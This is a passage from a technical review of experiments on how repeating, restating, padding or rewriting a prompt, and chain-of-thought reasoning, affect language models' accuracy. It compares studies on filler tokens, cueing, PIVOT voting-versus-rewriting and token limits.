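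Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, isolated this limit by giving 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage, with the same material in two orders. Their average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and answer options. In the second order, the representations of the options cannot include anything from the passage, and accuracy was nearly the same as with no passage.

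Showing the models five examples of the passage-last order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, so unfamiliarity with that order does not explain the gap. The models also still had access to the options, since they could repeat them about as accurately as in the other order, or more accurately. BERT and similar models, whose attention runs in both directions, showed almost no gap.

Ok and Lee then changed what the options could attend to. In the passage-first order, they blocked attention from the options to the passage, and accuracy fell to 42.5%, well below the passage-last score, so the block probably lowered accuracy in other ways too. In the passage-last order, repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy to 62.8%, which closed more than half of the gap between the two orders.

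Repeating the whole question can have a similar effect. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced Re-Reading, a prompt that gives the question, then the words "Read the question again:" and the question once more. Early words in the second copy can attend to late words in the first. On GSM8K, this raised text-davinci-003's accuracy from 19.5% to 24.8% with direct answering and from 59.0% to 61.6% with chain of thought. Two or three readings worked best.

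ChatGPT gained less consistently. With direct answering, Re-Reading lowered its score on four of seven arithmetic tests, by 4.3 points on one and by about a point on the other three. Xu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had learned to write out steps on these tests without being asked, and that the extra instruction disrupted this.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) ran a broader experiment in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the entire prompt twice and told them not to reason. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce three or four significant improvements and about as many significant declines.

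The largest gains came on tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the effect. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, repeating the prompt raised its accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. Repetition also helped more on multiple-choice tests when the options came before the question, as the left-to-right explanation predicts. The outputs did not get longer, so the models had not written out more reasoning. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help.

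Repeating the prompt can still make answers worse. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim et al., 2026) tested repetition on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The average over seven tests rose from 66.9% to 68.5%, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 62.5% to 60.3%. Appending a summary instead gave an average of 67.9%. Repeating only the hardest-to-predict tokens, about 15% of the total, gave 68.3%, so most of the benefit seems to come from a small part of the prompt.

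In these experiments, a person or program supplied the second copy. A model that restates a question writes the second copy itself and could benefit in the same way. This may be why restating helped in Mekala and colleagues' experiments even when the distractor remained.

### More room to compute

Every token between the question and the answer gives the model another position at which each layer computes, and later positions can use the results. Even a row of dots could therefore help. Researchers test this with filler tokens, which are the same for every problem, and with pause tokens, which are special symbols that developers add to a model's vocabulary.

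Early tests of filler text gave mostly negative results. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly. Small transformers could learn to use filler only after training on tasks whose parts can be worked out in parallel. Pause tokens helped when developers included them from the start of training, but gave mixed results when added later.

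Some newer models benefit from filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had to answer immediately. One task was to add a number to a numerical fact, such as Mozart's age at death. Putting dots or a simple count after the question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%.

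Filler placed before the question did not improve the answers. The models cannot attend to the question from those positions, so they can't use them to work on it. They seem to need extra positions after the question for computation, not just a longer prompt.

Brauer and colleagues also looked for this computation inside the models. When DeepSeek had to add two numbers it had recalled, the researchers could read the first number from the early filler positions, the second from later ones, and the sum just before the answer. On problems DeepSeek got wrong, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

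To test whether the model used these numbers, they replaced the internal states at one problem's filler positions with those from another problem. On the one-fact task with 100 dots, the model then gave the other problem's answer 13% of the time. That answer's average rank among the model's possible outputs also rose from about 96th to 11th. This is strong evidence that the filler positions carry information about the problem, though the swap alone usually didn't determine the answer.

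*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 13 models on nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication. The table gives results for seven of them, without filler and with a count from 1 to 100 before the answer.

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
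| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Four of the 13 models gained more than 8 points on arithmetic, while the other nine changed by 3 points or less. GPT-5.5 scored over 98% on both tasks without filler, so the strongest models can't improve much on such tasks.

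Filler can improve an answer even when the model can't use it to work on the problem. In one case, multiplication with no examples in the prompt, Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B still benefited from filler when they prevented the filler positions from attending to anything earlier. Those positions could not have processed the question. The extra tokens may have helped by changing the answer's position or how attention was spread over the prompt.

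### Why padding failed in one study and helped in others

Padding with full stops had no effect in Leviathan and colleagues' experiments, but padding with dots helped in experiments by Brauer and colleagues. The age of the models cannot fully explain this difference, because both groups tested DeepSeek V3.

The prompts differed, however. Brauer and colleagues included five solved examples that contained filler, whereas Leviathan and colleagues' printed prompts contain no examples and tell the model to ignore the full stops. Examples can greatly change the effect of filler. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the types of filler that did the most harm without examples gave the largest gains with ten examples.

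The tasks differed too. Brauer and colleagues chose short problems with one or two hidden intermediate values, which a model can compute at the filler positions. Finding the 25th name in a list mainly requires linking each name to its place, and a second copy of the list helps with this, but dots can't. Length may also have mattered, since very long filler worked less well in Brauer and colleagues' tests.

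The two results are therefore compatible. The padding test shows that length alone did not produce the gains from repetition, but it does not rule out a benefit from extra positions. On short arithmetic problems, a second copy of the question might help partly by adding such positions, as filler does.

### Intermediate results

Filler gives a model more positions to work with, but it doesn't add layers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can only use results from the one below, so a single pass allows only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. The model can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result into the text and then processing that text from the first layer up.

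Suppose someone rearranges five cups many times and the question is where each cup ends up. This is easy for a model that writes down the new order after every move. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the moves within its fixed number of layers, which gets harder as the number of moves grows. Writing filler dots before the answer doesn't solve this, because the dots don't record where the cups are.

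In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the number of tokens a transformer writes limits what it can compute.

| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, namely problems solvable with very little memory |
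| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can compute, including the final order of the cups |
| Any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time |

The key result is that a transformer that writes *t* tokens can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each token records what changed in that step, and attention lets the transformer look up earlier records. In symbols, with *t*(*n*) tokens for an input of length *n*:

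TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left side is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in *t*(*n*) steps, the middle is the set transformers can solve with *t*(*n*) intermediate tokens, and the right side is the set a Turing machine can solve with about *t*(*n*) + log *n* memory.

These results assume that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results also use an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design. They prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. The result that transformers cannot simulate finite-state machines without intermediate tokens also assumes that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth can grow slowly with the input. Most researchers believe that these classes differ, but nobody has proved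 it.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied the task of evaluating an arithmetic expression and giving the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number. They proved, under the same assumption, that for any fixed number of layers and any width that grows only polynomially with the problem size, there is some size at which no such transformer can always answer correctly without intermediate steps. The theorem does not specify that size, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular model will fail on a particular school problem.

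*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) reached a similar conclusion under stricter limits on numerical precision. It also found that chain of thought helped greatly on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as combining many rearrangements or squaring a number repeatedly. The benefit was largest for transformers with few layers.

### What happens when the intermediate text is removed

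*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on accuracy that holds for every transformer, however it is trained. Theorems about what some transformer could do, by contrast, don't establish what trained models do. The limit, or "ceiling", is the best accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth and limited size can reach on a task. A model cannot exceed it when filler or a plain restatement of the question replaces its chain of thought. Gains from filler and repetition are consistent with the theorem, because a model may score well below the ceiling when it answers directly.

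Problems like the cup example provide a clear test because researchers know that, for some of them, the best possible accuracy without intermediate text is no better than guessing. Small transformers that wrote the running result after each move solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 moves. When He and colleagues erased this text before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Transformers that had learned to answer without intermediate text solved short lists but failed on longer ones.

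The researchers also erased open reasoning models' chains of thought on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences in a chain did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain.

This second experiment is harder to interpret because nobody knows the ceiling for these tests, and because a finished chain often states the answer, so erasing the chain also removes the answer. Having the answer in the chain would also explain why the order of the sentences hardly mattered. The drop shows that the models could not simply produce the answer again from the question, but not how many dependent steps each problem needed.

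Broader evidence fits the same explanation. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models, and found that chain of thought mainly helps with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, it made almost no difference unless the question or response contained an equals sign, which usually indicates some calculation.

An elaboration can provide this benefit only if it partly solves the problem, as GPT-4's rephrasing of the coin puzzle did. A rewrite that only defines "flip" more clearly leaves the model to work out all the flips when it answers.

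### Cues from training data

An instruction can also help because of the kind of text that usually follows it in the training data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied this in base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. They fixed the first two tokens of each response and let the model write the rest.

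For the open model Olmo-3-7B, the best opening found in the search was a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay". This opening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, scored 75%. That training also made the model much more likely to produce the same opening.

In a separate experiment, the word helped only when it appeared early. The model scored 38% with no added word and about 70% when Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph. When they inserted it at the start of a later paragraph, accuracy fell to between 23% and 30%, probably because the earlier text had already determined what kind of response the model was writing.

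Longer responses do not fully explain the gain either. Opening with "Okay" raised the average length from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced responses twice that long and scored below the model's usual accuracy. The advantage also held when the researchers cut off all responses at the same length, for every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

The most convincing evidence comes from changing the training data. In a late stage of Olmo's training, 83% of the artificial reasoning examples began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout this data and repeated a shortened version of that stage. Responses that began with "Chicken" scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% after the same training on unedited data. The model trained on unedited data responded to one factorisation problem by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets.

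They also replaced the instruction "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text. Afterwards, "Think duck duck goose" scored 17%, up from 6%, while "Think step by step" scored 15%. The new phrase describes no method, so its effect must come from the text that surrounded it in training.

The effect may be weaker in other models. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and Olmo's data pairs one word with reasoning unusually often. Wang and colleagues also did not test instructions to rephrase a problem. Still, cueing could help explain why "repeat" lowered accuracy and "reiterate" raised it in Mekala and colleagues' experiments.

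Cueing and intermediate results can work together. In the sum Σₑ p(e|c) · p(a|c,e), a cue changes p(e|c), the chance that the model writes a useful elaboration. For example, "Okay" contains no mathematics but makes the model more likely to write some. Intermediate results affect p(a|c,e), the chance of a given answer once the elaboration is written.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation has its best evidence on different tasks, and each needs a different comparison.

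| Explanation | Best-supported tasks | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Second reading | Finding items in a list, or judging options that come before the passage | A second copy of the question against filler of the same length |
| More room to compute | Short arithmetic, or combining one or two recalled facts, with an immediate answer | Filler after the question against the same filler before it |
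| Intermediate results | Mathematics, logic and tracking repeated changes | Elaborations of the same length with and without partial results |
| Cueing | Mathematics and code in some base models | Different opening words, with equal limits on the length of the response |

A fair test must keep the model, the solved examples and the required answer format the same, and control how much working the model writes after the elaboration.

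To separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the text it produces, researchers can save an elaboration and insert it word for word under several instructions. If the gain stays the same, the text is responsible, but if it changes with the instruction, cueing probably plays a part. To check whether an elaboration's content matters, they can also insert one written for a different problem but similar in length and style.

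Deng and colleagues' instruction to rephrase and expand could have worked in all four ways at once. A better test on the coin puzzles would have the model answer "Yes" or "No" immediately after each of four texts: the original question repeated, filler, a rephrasing without the state of the coin, and a rephrasing that includes it. If only the last text helped, the gain would come from solving part of the puzzle rather than from wording it better.

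## Which problems gain and which lose?

Elaboration mostly helps on problems a model often gets wrong, and it can easily hurt on problems the model usually gets right. GPT-2's gains and losses on logic puzzles roughly followed this pattern. This is partly because the better a model does without elaborating, the larger the share of its elaborations that must be good to raise accuracy. With invented numbers again, suppose accuracy is 90% after a good elaboration and 20% after a bad one. If 60% of elaborations are good, average accuracy is 62%. That is a large improvement for a model that gets 40% right by answering directly, but a large loss for one that gets 85% right.

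More generally, let *g* and *b* be the accuracy after good and bad elaborations, *d* the accuracy of direct answering and *q* the share of elaborations that are good. If *d* lies between *b* and *g*, elaborating helps on average when

q > (d − b) / (g − b)

The break-even share is about 29% (0.20 / 0.70) when direct accuracy is 40%, and about 93% (0.65 / 0.70) when it is 85%.

Experiments more often report how many answers changed. If elaboration corrects a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, accuracy changes by

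(1 − d) · f − d · s

A method that corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 6% of right ones would add 15.6 points when the model's accuracy without elaboration is 40%, but it would lose 0.6 points when that accuracy is 85%. It is therefore better to elaborate selectively, which requires predicting which problems will benefit.

### How much the wording matters

Wording can change how hard a problem is for a model, as it does for people who solve different versions of the Tower of Hanoi. In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase problems from GSM8K and then solve each version 40 times. The paraphrase raised the share of correct answers by more than 25 percentage points for 11.7% of the problems and lowered it by more than 25 points for 13%.

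In one problem, Jenna has 4 roommates and they split a monthly electricity bill of $100. Five people share the bill, so each pays $240 a year, but the model usually divided by four and answered $300. The paraphrase said Jenna shares an apartment with 4 other people, and accuracy rose from 15% to 95%. In another problem, Howie buys a vanilla and a chocolate cupcake for each of 27 people, which makes 54 cupcakes. The paraphrase made it less clear that everyone gets two, and accuracy fell from 80% to 25%.

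Rewriting can help more when the original wording suits the model badly. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases, each in a clinician's style and in two styles meant to resemble a patient's. One case involved a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, who had no hallucinations. Most models chose the right diagnosis from the clinical version. When given a version in which the patient denied seeing "phantoms or spirits", most chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations.

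Eleven open models then rewrote each case as a clinical summary and answered from the summary. This raised accuracy on the patient-style cases from 54.7% to 58.6%, but lowered it on the clinical ones from 64.5% to 63.3%. Chain of thought without a rewrite did equally well on the patient-style cases and better on the clinical ones (67.6%). The averages exclude a twelfth model, which mostly failed to produce usable answers from its rewrites. Including it would turn the overall gain into a loss.

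### What the best rewrite could add

Zhang and colleagues tested whether different problems need different rewrites. A program and GPT-4o checked that each rewrite was "legal" (the same task, with none of the solution revealed), and people checked a sample. The rewrites came in three families:

- **Decomposition** lists the sub-goals of the problem.
- **Typed reformulation** presents the problem as a different kind of task, such as checking a claim or making a plan.
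- **Concept reduction** removes story detail, at three levels that range from light trimming to near-symbolic notation.

The problems came from eight tests of mathematics, logic and coding. Zhang and colleagues used 1,064 of them to look for patterns and held out another 1,064. Eight models attempted every version of each problem with the same chain-of-thought prompt. All eight received the same rewrites, so in most cases a model was working from a rewrite it had not written. The table gives average accuracy on the first set.

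| Version of the problem | Rewrites per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 56.0% |
| Decomposition | One | 60.5% |
| Typed reformulation | One or more, best result counted | 63.4% |
| Concept reduction | Three, best result counted | 68.6% |
| Original or any rewrite | All of them, best result counted | 83.6% |

The study's headline gain of 27.6 points comes from the last row. It is an oracle result, which counts a problem as solved if the model got any version right. Extra attempts raise such a score even when wording makes no difference. For example, a model that guesses at random on a question with two possible answers will be right at least once in six attempts 98% of the time.

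Decomposition is the only family with a single rewrite per problem, so its gain of 4.5 points is the only one in the table that a user could get by rewriting every problem. More than half of that gain came from GPT-4o-mini, which improved by 19.3 points. The other seven models gained an average of 2.4 points, though one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lost 2.7.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of extra attempts only for GPT-4o-mini. Counting the best of six attempts at the original problem raised its accuracy from 43.7% to 54.8%. Accuracy was 60.3% with the original plus five free paraphrases, and 76.0% with the original plus a fixed set of structured rewrites. Extra attempts alone could therefore explain about a third of the gain from structured rewrites. The rest is evidence that the kind of rewrite matters, but the effect might be smaller for the other models because GPT-4o-mini responded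 unusually well to decomposition.

### Which rewrite suits which problem

Decomposition worked best on problems about finding an item (+8.7 points) or choosing a category (+16.7). Typed reformulation lowered accuracy on both by about 24 points. Concept reduction worked best on questions that ask for an explanation (+33.7) or a judgement about causes (+23.2). Typed reformulation was best for optimisation, design, verification and planning, although the set contained only 46 planning problems. For plain calculation, concept reduction (+6.8) and typed reformulation (+6.0) did about equally well.

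The gains from concept reduction look larger than they would be in practice because they count the best of three attempts. The losses from typed reformulation are more convincing because they appeared even though counting the best attempt can only raise a score.

Typed reformulation helped GPT-4o-mini with the coding task of adding a tuple, a fixed sequence of values, to a list. Given the original command, the model wrote code that changed the existing list and failed the test. When given a rewrite that asked what the list should look like afterwards, it wrote code that returned a new list and passed. The rewrite may have made it clearer what the code had to return.

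The same family led to a wrong answer on a question about how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work. The rewrite turned the question into an evaluation of policy and added detail to the scenario. The model had answered the original correctly, but after the rewrite it missed a cue about what would otherwise have happened. The added detail seems to break the study's rule against new facts, so the checks did not catch every faulty rewrite.

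### Choosing before the answer is known

Zhang and colleagues turned these patterns into a rule for the held-out problems. They gave GPT-4o each problem and a table showing which family had worked best for each type, and it either chose a rewrite or kept the original. Its instructions favoured the original when it was unsure or the problem was already short and explicit. A filter then rejected faulty rewrites.

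In the "blind" condition, GPT-4o chose without the table. In the random condition, a program made the choices at random and applied the filter.

| Method | Problems rewritten | Change on those problems | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 18.7% | +11.0 points | +2.0 points |
| Random choice | 18.1% | +0.8 points | −0.3 points |
| Blind choice | 19.5% | −5.6 points | −1.7 points |

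Blind rewriting made 13.0% of the previously correct answers wrong, compared with 1.3% for the learned rule. On the problems rewritten under the rule, Llama-3.1-8B gained 31.2 points but GPT-5-mini gained only 2.0, or 4 problems out of 199. Overall, the rule added 3.0 points in logic, 0.5 in mathematics and almost nothing in coding. The held-out problems came from the same eight tests as the training problems, so the rule may work less well on other tests.

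Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Problems that keep their original wording should keep their original answers, so the overall change should equal the share of problems rewritten times the change on those problems. This roughly holds for the learned rule on all eight models. With blind rewriting, however, Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.7 points overall but only 1.0 point on the 19.5% of problems that were rewritten, which would lower the total by only 0.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a similar mismatch in the random condition. These mismatches make the estimate of how much blind rewriting hurts less reliable than the evidence that the learned rule helps.

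A model can also learn to choose by trial and error. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite What Matters*, used reinforcement learning to train a version of Qwen2.5-7B to translate, restructure and clarify questions for a copy of the same model without that training. On 2,750 arithmetic questions in 11 languages, the rewrites corrected 402 answers and spoiled 110. The model got about 65% right without rewrites, so the rewrites corrected about 42% of its wrong answers and spoiled 6% of its right ones, a net gain of about 10 points. At the same rates, a model that already got 85% right would gain only about 1 point.

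### Voting or rewriting

Majority voting is another way to use extra computation, and it can be combined with rewriting. Zhou and colleagues' method, Self-Consistency-over-Paraphrases (SCoP), spreads a fixed number of attempts over several paraphrases and returns the most common answer. They compared it with ordinary voting on four mathematics tests and two models, using 40 attempts each time.

Using all 40 attempts on a single paraphrase did worse than ordinary voting in seven of the eight comparisons. Spreading them over eight paraphrases did better in all eight, mostly by 0.5 to 3 points. Zhou and colleagues explain that good paraphrases concentrate the model's answers on the right one, while bad paraphrases mostly scatter them over different wrong answers, which have little effect on the vote.

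Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, proposed using the model's own answers to decide when to rewrite. Their method, PIVOT, works as follows:

1. The model answers the original problem twice. If the answers agree, PIVOT returns that answer.
2. If they differ, the model answers twice more. If the new pair agrees, PIVOT returns their answer.
3. If the second pair also differs, the model rewrites the problem, solves the new version once and returns that answer.

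The chance that two independent answers agree is

Σₐ P(a|c)²

where P(a|c) is the chance that an attempt at problem *c* ends in answer *a*. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and two others 10% each. Two attempts then agree 66% of the time, and both pairs disagree only about 12% of the time. If five answers are equally likely, both pairs disagree 64% of the time. PIVOT therefore mostly rewrites problems on which the model has no clear favourite.

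Lin and colleagues sorted problems by these checks and tried both strategies on every group to test whether disagreement is a useful signal. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy with six-answer voting, then with one rewrite and one solution.

| Test | First pair agreed | Second pair agreed | Neither pair agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.1% / 93.4% | 68.0% / 66.5% | 39.7% / 68.3% |
| Gaokao (Chinese university entrance exam) | 88.0% / 85.8% | 63.2% / 55.2% | 28.0% / 58.0% |
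| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 65.4% / 61.1% | 44.8% / 38.1% | 4.1% / 27.8% |

Voting did better whenever a pair agreed, and rewriting did much better when neither pair agreed. This fits the break-even calculation, since a rewrite can do little harm when the model rarely gets a problem right. It also mattered which problems went to each route. When Lin and colleagues assigned the same number of problems to each route at random, average accuracy on the three tests was 72.6%, compared with 79.3% for PIVOT.

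They then compared full methods on seven mathematics tests. Each method could use up to six generations per problem, including the rewrite, of up to 8,000 tokens each. PIVOT averaged 75.8% with Qwen3-8B, against 68.9% for majority voting and 61.3% for a single answer. It beat voting by 5.2 points with Qwen3-4B and by 3.2 with a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On coding tests, Qwen3-8B scored 75.6% with PIVOT and 74.2% with voting.

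PIVOT also beat SCoP, but that comparison was less fair. Lin and colleagues gave SCoP only six generations, split into one paraphrase and five attempts. In the original SCoP study, a single paraphrase was the setting that usually lost to ordinary voting.

Two matching answers can both be wrong. In one run on OlympiadBench, PIVOT got 249 of 675 problems wrong. On 128 of these, the first two answers were wrong in the same way, so the model never rewrote the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that this risk grows when a model reasons at length. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when Qwen3's optional reasoning mode was on. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

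### Running out of tokens

PIVOT's advantage may come partly from the 8,000-token limit. A model that reaches the limit stops, often before giving an answer. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), lowering Qwen3-4B's limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 cut its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%.

Even 8,000 tokens are too few for many hard problems. Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 8,300 tokens across the seven tests in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026). One version trained to write less still averaged more than 10,000 tokens on AIME problems.

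Answers cut off by the token limit can look like disagreement, and a simpler version of the question might lead to a shorter solution that fits. Lin and colleagues do not report how many answers reached the limit, but they repeated the main comparison with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy for a single answer, voting and PIVOT, in that order. The bottom row also includes two easier tests.

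| Test | 8,000-token limit | 16,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.4 / 87.6 / 92.8 | 91.6 / 93.9 / 95.2 |
| Gaokao | 77.7 / 79.7 / 82.9 | 82.9 / 84.2 / 86.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 46.4 / 50.7 / 61.9 | 60.7 / 64.7 / 67.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 / 50.0 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 70.0 / 80.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 / 33.3 / 43.3 | 46.7 / 53.3 / 66.7 |
| Average of seven tests | 61.3 / 68.9 / 75.8 | 76.2 / 79.6 / 83.8 |

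With the higher limit, a single ordinary answer scored 76.2%, about the same as PIVOT with the lower limit (75.8%). PIVOT's lead over voting shrank from 6.9 points to 4.2 with Qwen3-8B, from 5.2 to 2.0 with Qwen3-4B, and from 3.2 to 2.3 with the Llama model. On OlympiadBench, its lead with Qwen3-8B fell from 11.2 points to 2.6.

Most of PIVOT's remaining lead over voting came from the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. PIVOT solved three more problems than voting on one set and four more on the other. On the other five tests, its average lead was about 1 point. Some answers may still have been too long, since Qwen3-4B's longest answers on AIME 2024 reached about 18,000 tokens in *DiffAdapt* (2025).

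The token limit also weakens another of the paper's results. At 8,000 tokens, PIVOT beat an oracle score that counted a problem as solved if any of six ordinary answers was right. Lin and colleagues present this as a benefit of rewriting beyond choosing among ordinary answers. But raising the limit to 16,000 tokens had much the same effect as rewriting, since a single ordinary answer then matched or beat the same oracle score on all three tests in that comparison.

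### What harmful rewrites get wrong

Lin and colleagues trace harmful rewrites mainly to overcompression, in which the model removes something the solution needs. In one problem, 50 people join a football club, 60 join a table tennis club and 70 join at least one of the two. The question is how likely a football player is to play table tennis too. Since 50 + 60 − 70 = 40 people joined both, the answer is 40/50, or 0.8. The model's rewrite kept only the final question, although the prompt included an instruction to keep important numbers. The model then made up numbers and answered 1/3.

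The standard prompt asked for a shorter problem. On the OlympiadBench problems where neither pair agreed, its rewrites corrected 31.0% of the answers and spoiled 2.8%. Rewrites from a prompt that asked the model to make implicit conditions explicit, without shortening or omitting anything, corrected 29.4% and spoiled 1.4%. The difference in spoiled answers is only about two problems, but the result suggests a rewrite doesn't need to be shorter to help.

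Some rewrites made no difference because the wording hadn't caused the error. The model repeated a rounding error, or gave a correct set of numbers in a notation that the grader rejected. One problem depended on a number that the solver would "receive from position 7", but neither version gave that number.

Even a trained rewriter often loses facts. About 11% of Qi and colleagues' rewrites lacked at least one number from the original, though some of these numbers may not have mattered. In the medical study, rewrites kept 96% of the facts in clinical cases but only 81% to 84% in patient-style ones. They also added facts. About a third of the patient-style rewrites gave a numeric age that the patient had not stated, typically off by 8 years. In a sample that Singh and colleagues examined, the chance of a right answer was 1 point lower for each clinically relevant addition.

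A model can do worse on a rewritten problem even when the rewrite preserves the meaning exactly. *RePro* (2026) describes rewritten competition problems whose answers the researchers verified with proofs. Qwen2-1.5B scored 21.1 points lower on the rewritten versions of the easiest problems than on the originals, possibly because it had memorised some of the originals. Other models improved, often because the rewrites clarified conditions or notation.

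### What it costs

PIVOT used about half as many tokens as six-answer voting because it stopped early on most problems. In one run, it averaged 2.6 generations per problem on MATH-500 and 3.0 on OlympiadBench, while voting always used six. But PIVOT always generates at least two answers, so it uses more tokens than a single answer with the same token limit. A single answer with a 16,000-token limit can use no more tokens than two answers with an 8,000-token limit each, and for Qwen3-8B it was about as accurate as PIVOT at the lower limit.

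Rewriting could save tokens if clearer questions led to shorter solutions. Qi and colleagues report an average output of 218 tokens with rewriting and 507 without it. But two of their comparison methods averaged exactly 512, which suggests that many answers reached a length limit. If so, the figures do not show how long the answers would have been without the limit, and part of the accuracy gain could again come from answers fitting within it.

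A fair comparison should give each method the same number of tokens, not just the same number of generations. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared repeated sampling with methods in which small models revise their own answers, using equal token budgets, and repeated sampling did better. Lin and colleagues measured token use but did not give voting and PIVOT equal token budgets.

### When to try a rewrite

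The two main studies suggest a practical order, starting with giving the model enough room to finish, because this accounted for much of PIVOT's apparent advantage. If two separate answers then agree, or the problem is already short and explicit, leaving the wording alone is usually better. If the answers keep disagreeing, a rewrite is worth trying. Listing sub-goals suits problems about finding or classifying something, and removing story detail suits questions about explanations and causes. The rewrite should keep every number and condition, and checking it against the original before using the answer is safer.

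This advice combines two signals, disagreement and problem type, that the studies tested separately. Using both might avoid more harmful rewrites than using either alone, but neither would reveal a mistake the model makes every time on a problem that looks clear.

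## Do models trained to reason still need to be asked?

Models trained to reason usually restate a problem unprompted, so telling them to do so adds little. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that three open reasoning models restated the question in 71% to 86% of their responses to GSM8K problems. Some evidence suggests that restating the question helps, but most of these models' written reasoning consists of planning, calculating and checking. The prompt's contents still matter, especially when they include irrelevant text.

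### Why training can favour restating

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program compares its final answers with the correct one. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely. In the version that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Re²*, each attempt *i* earns a reward *r* of 1 or 0, which the program converts into an "advantage":

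Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so an opening restatement gets as much credit as the decisive calculation. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It restates the problem in four attempts and gets three of those right, but gets only one of the other four right. The mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the attempts that restate the problem and −2 for the others, so training makes restating more likely.

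Restating can therefore become more common even if nobody requests it or rewards it directly. But it would also become more common if it only accompanied a more careful style that improved the answers. If the model restated the problem in all eight attempts, the advantages would cancel out, and training would neither encourage nor discourage restating.

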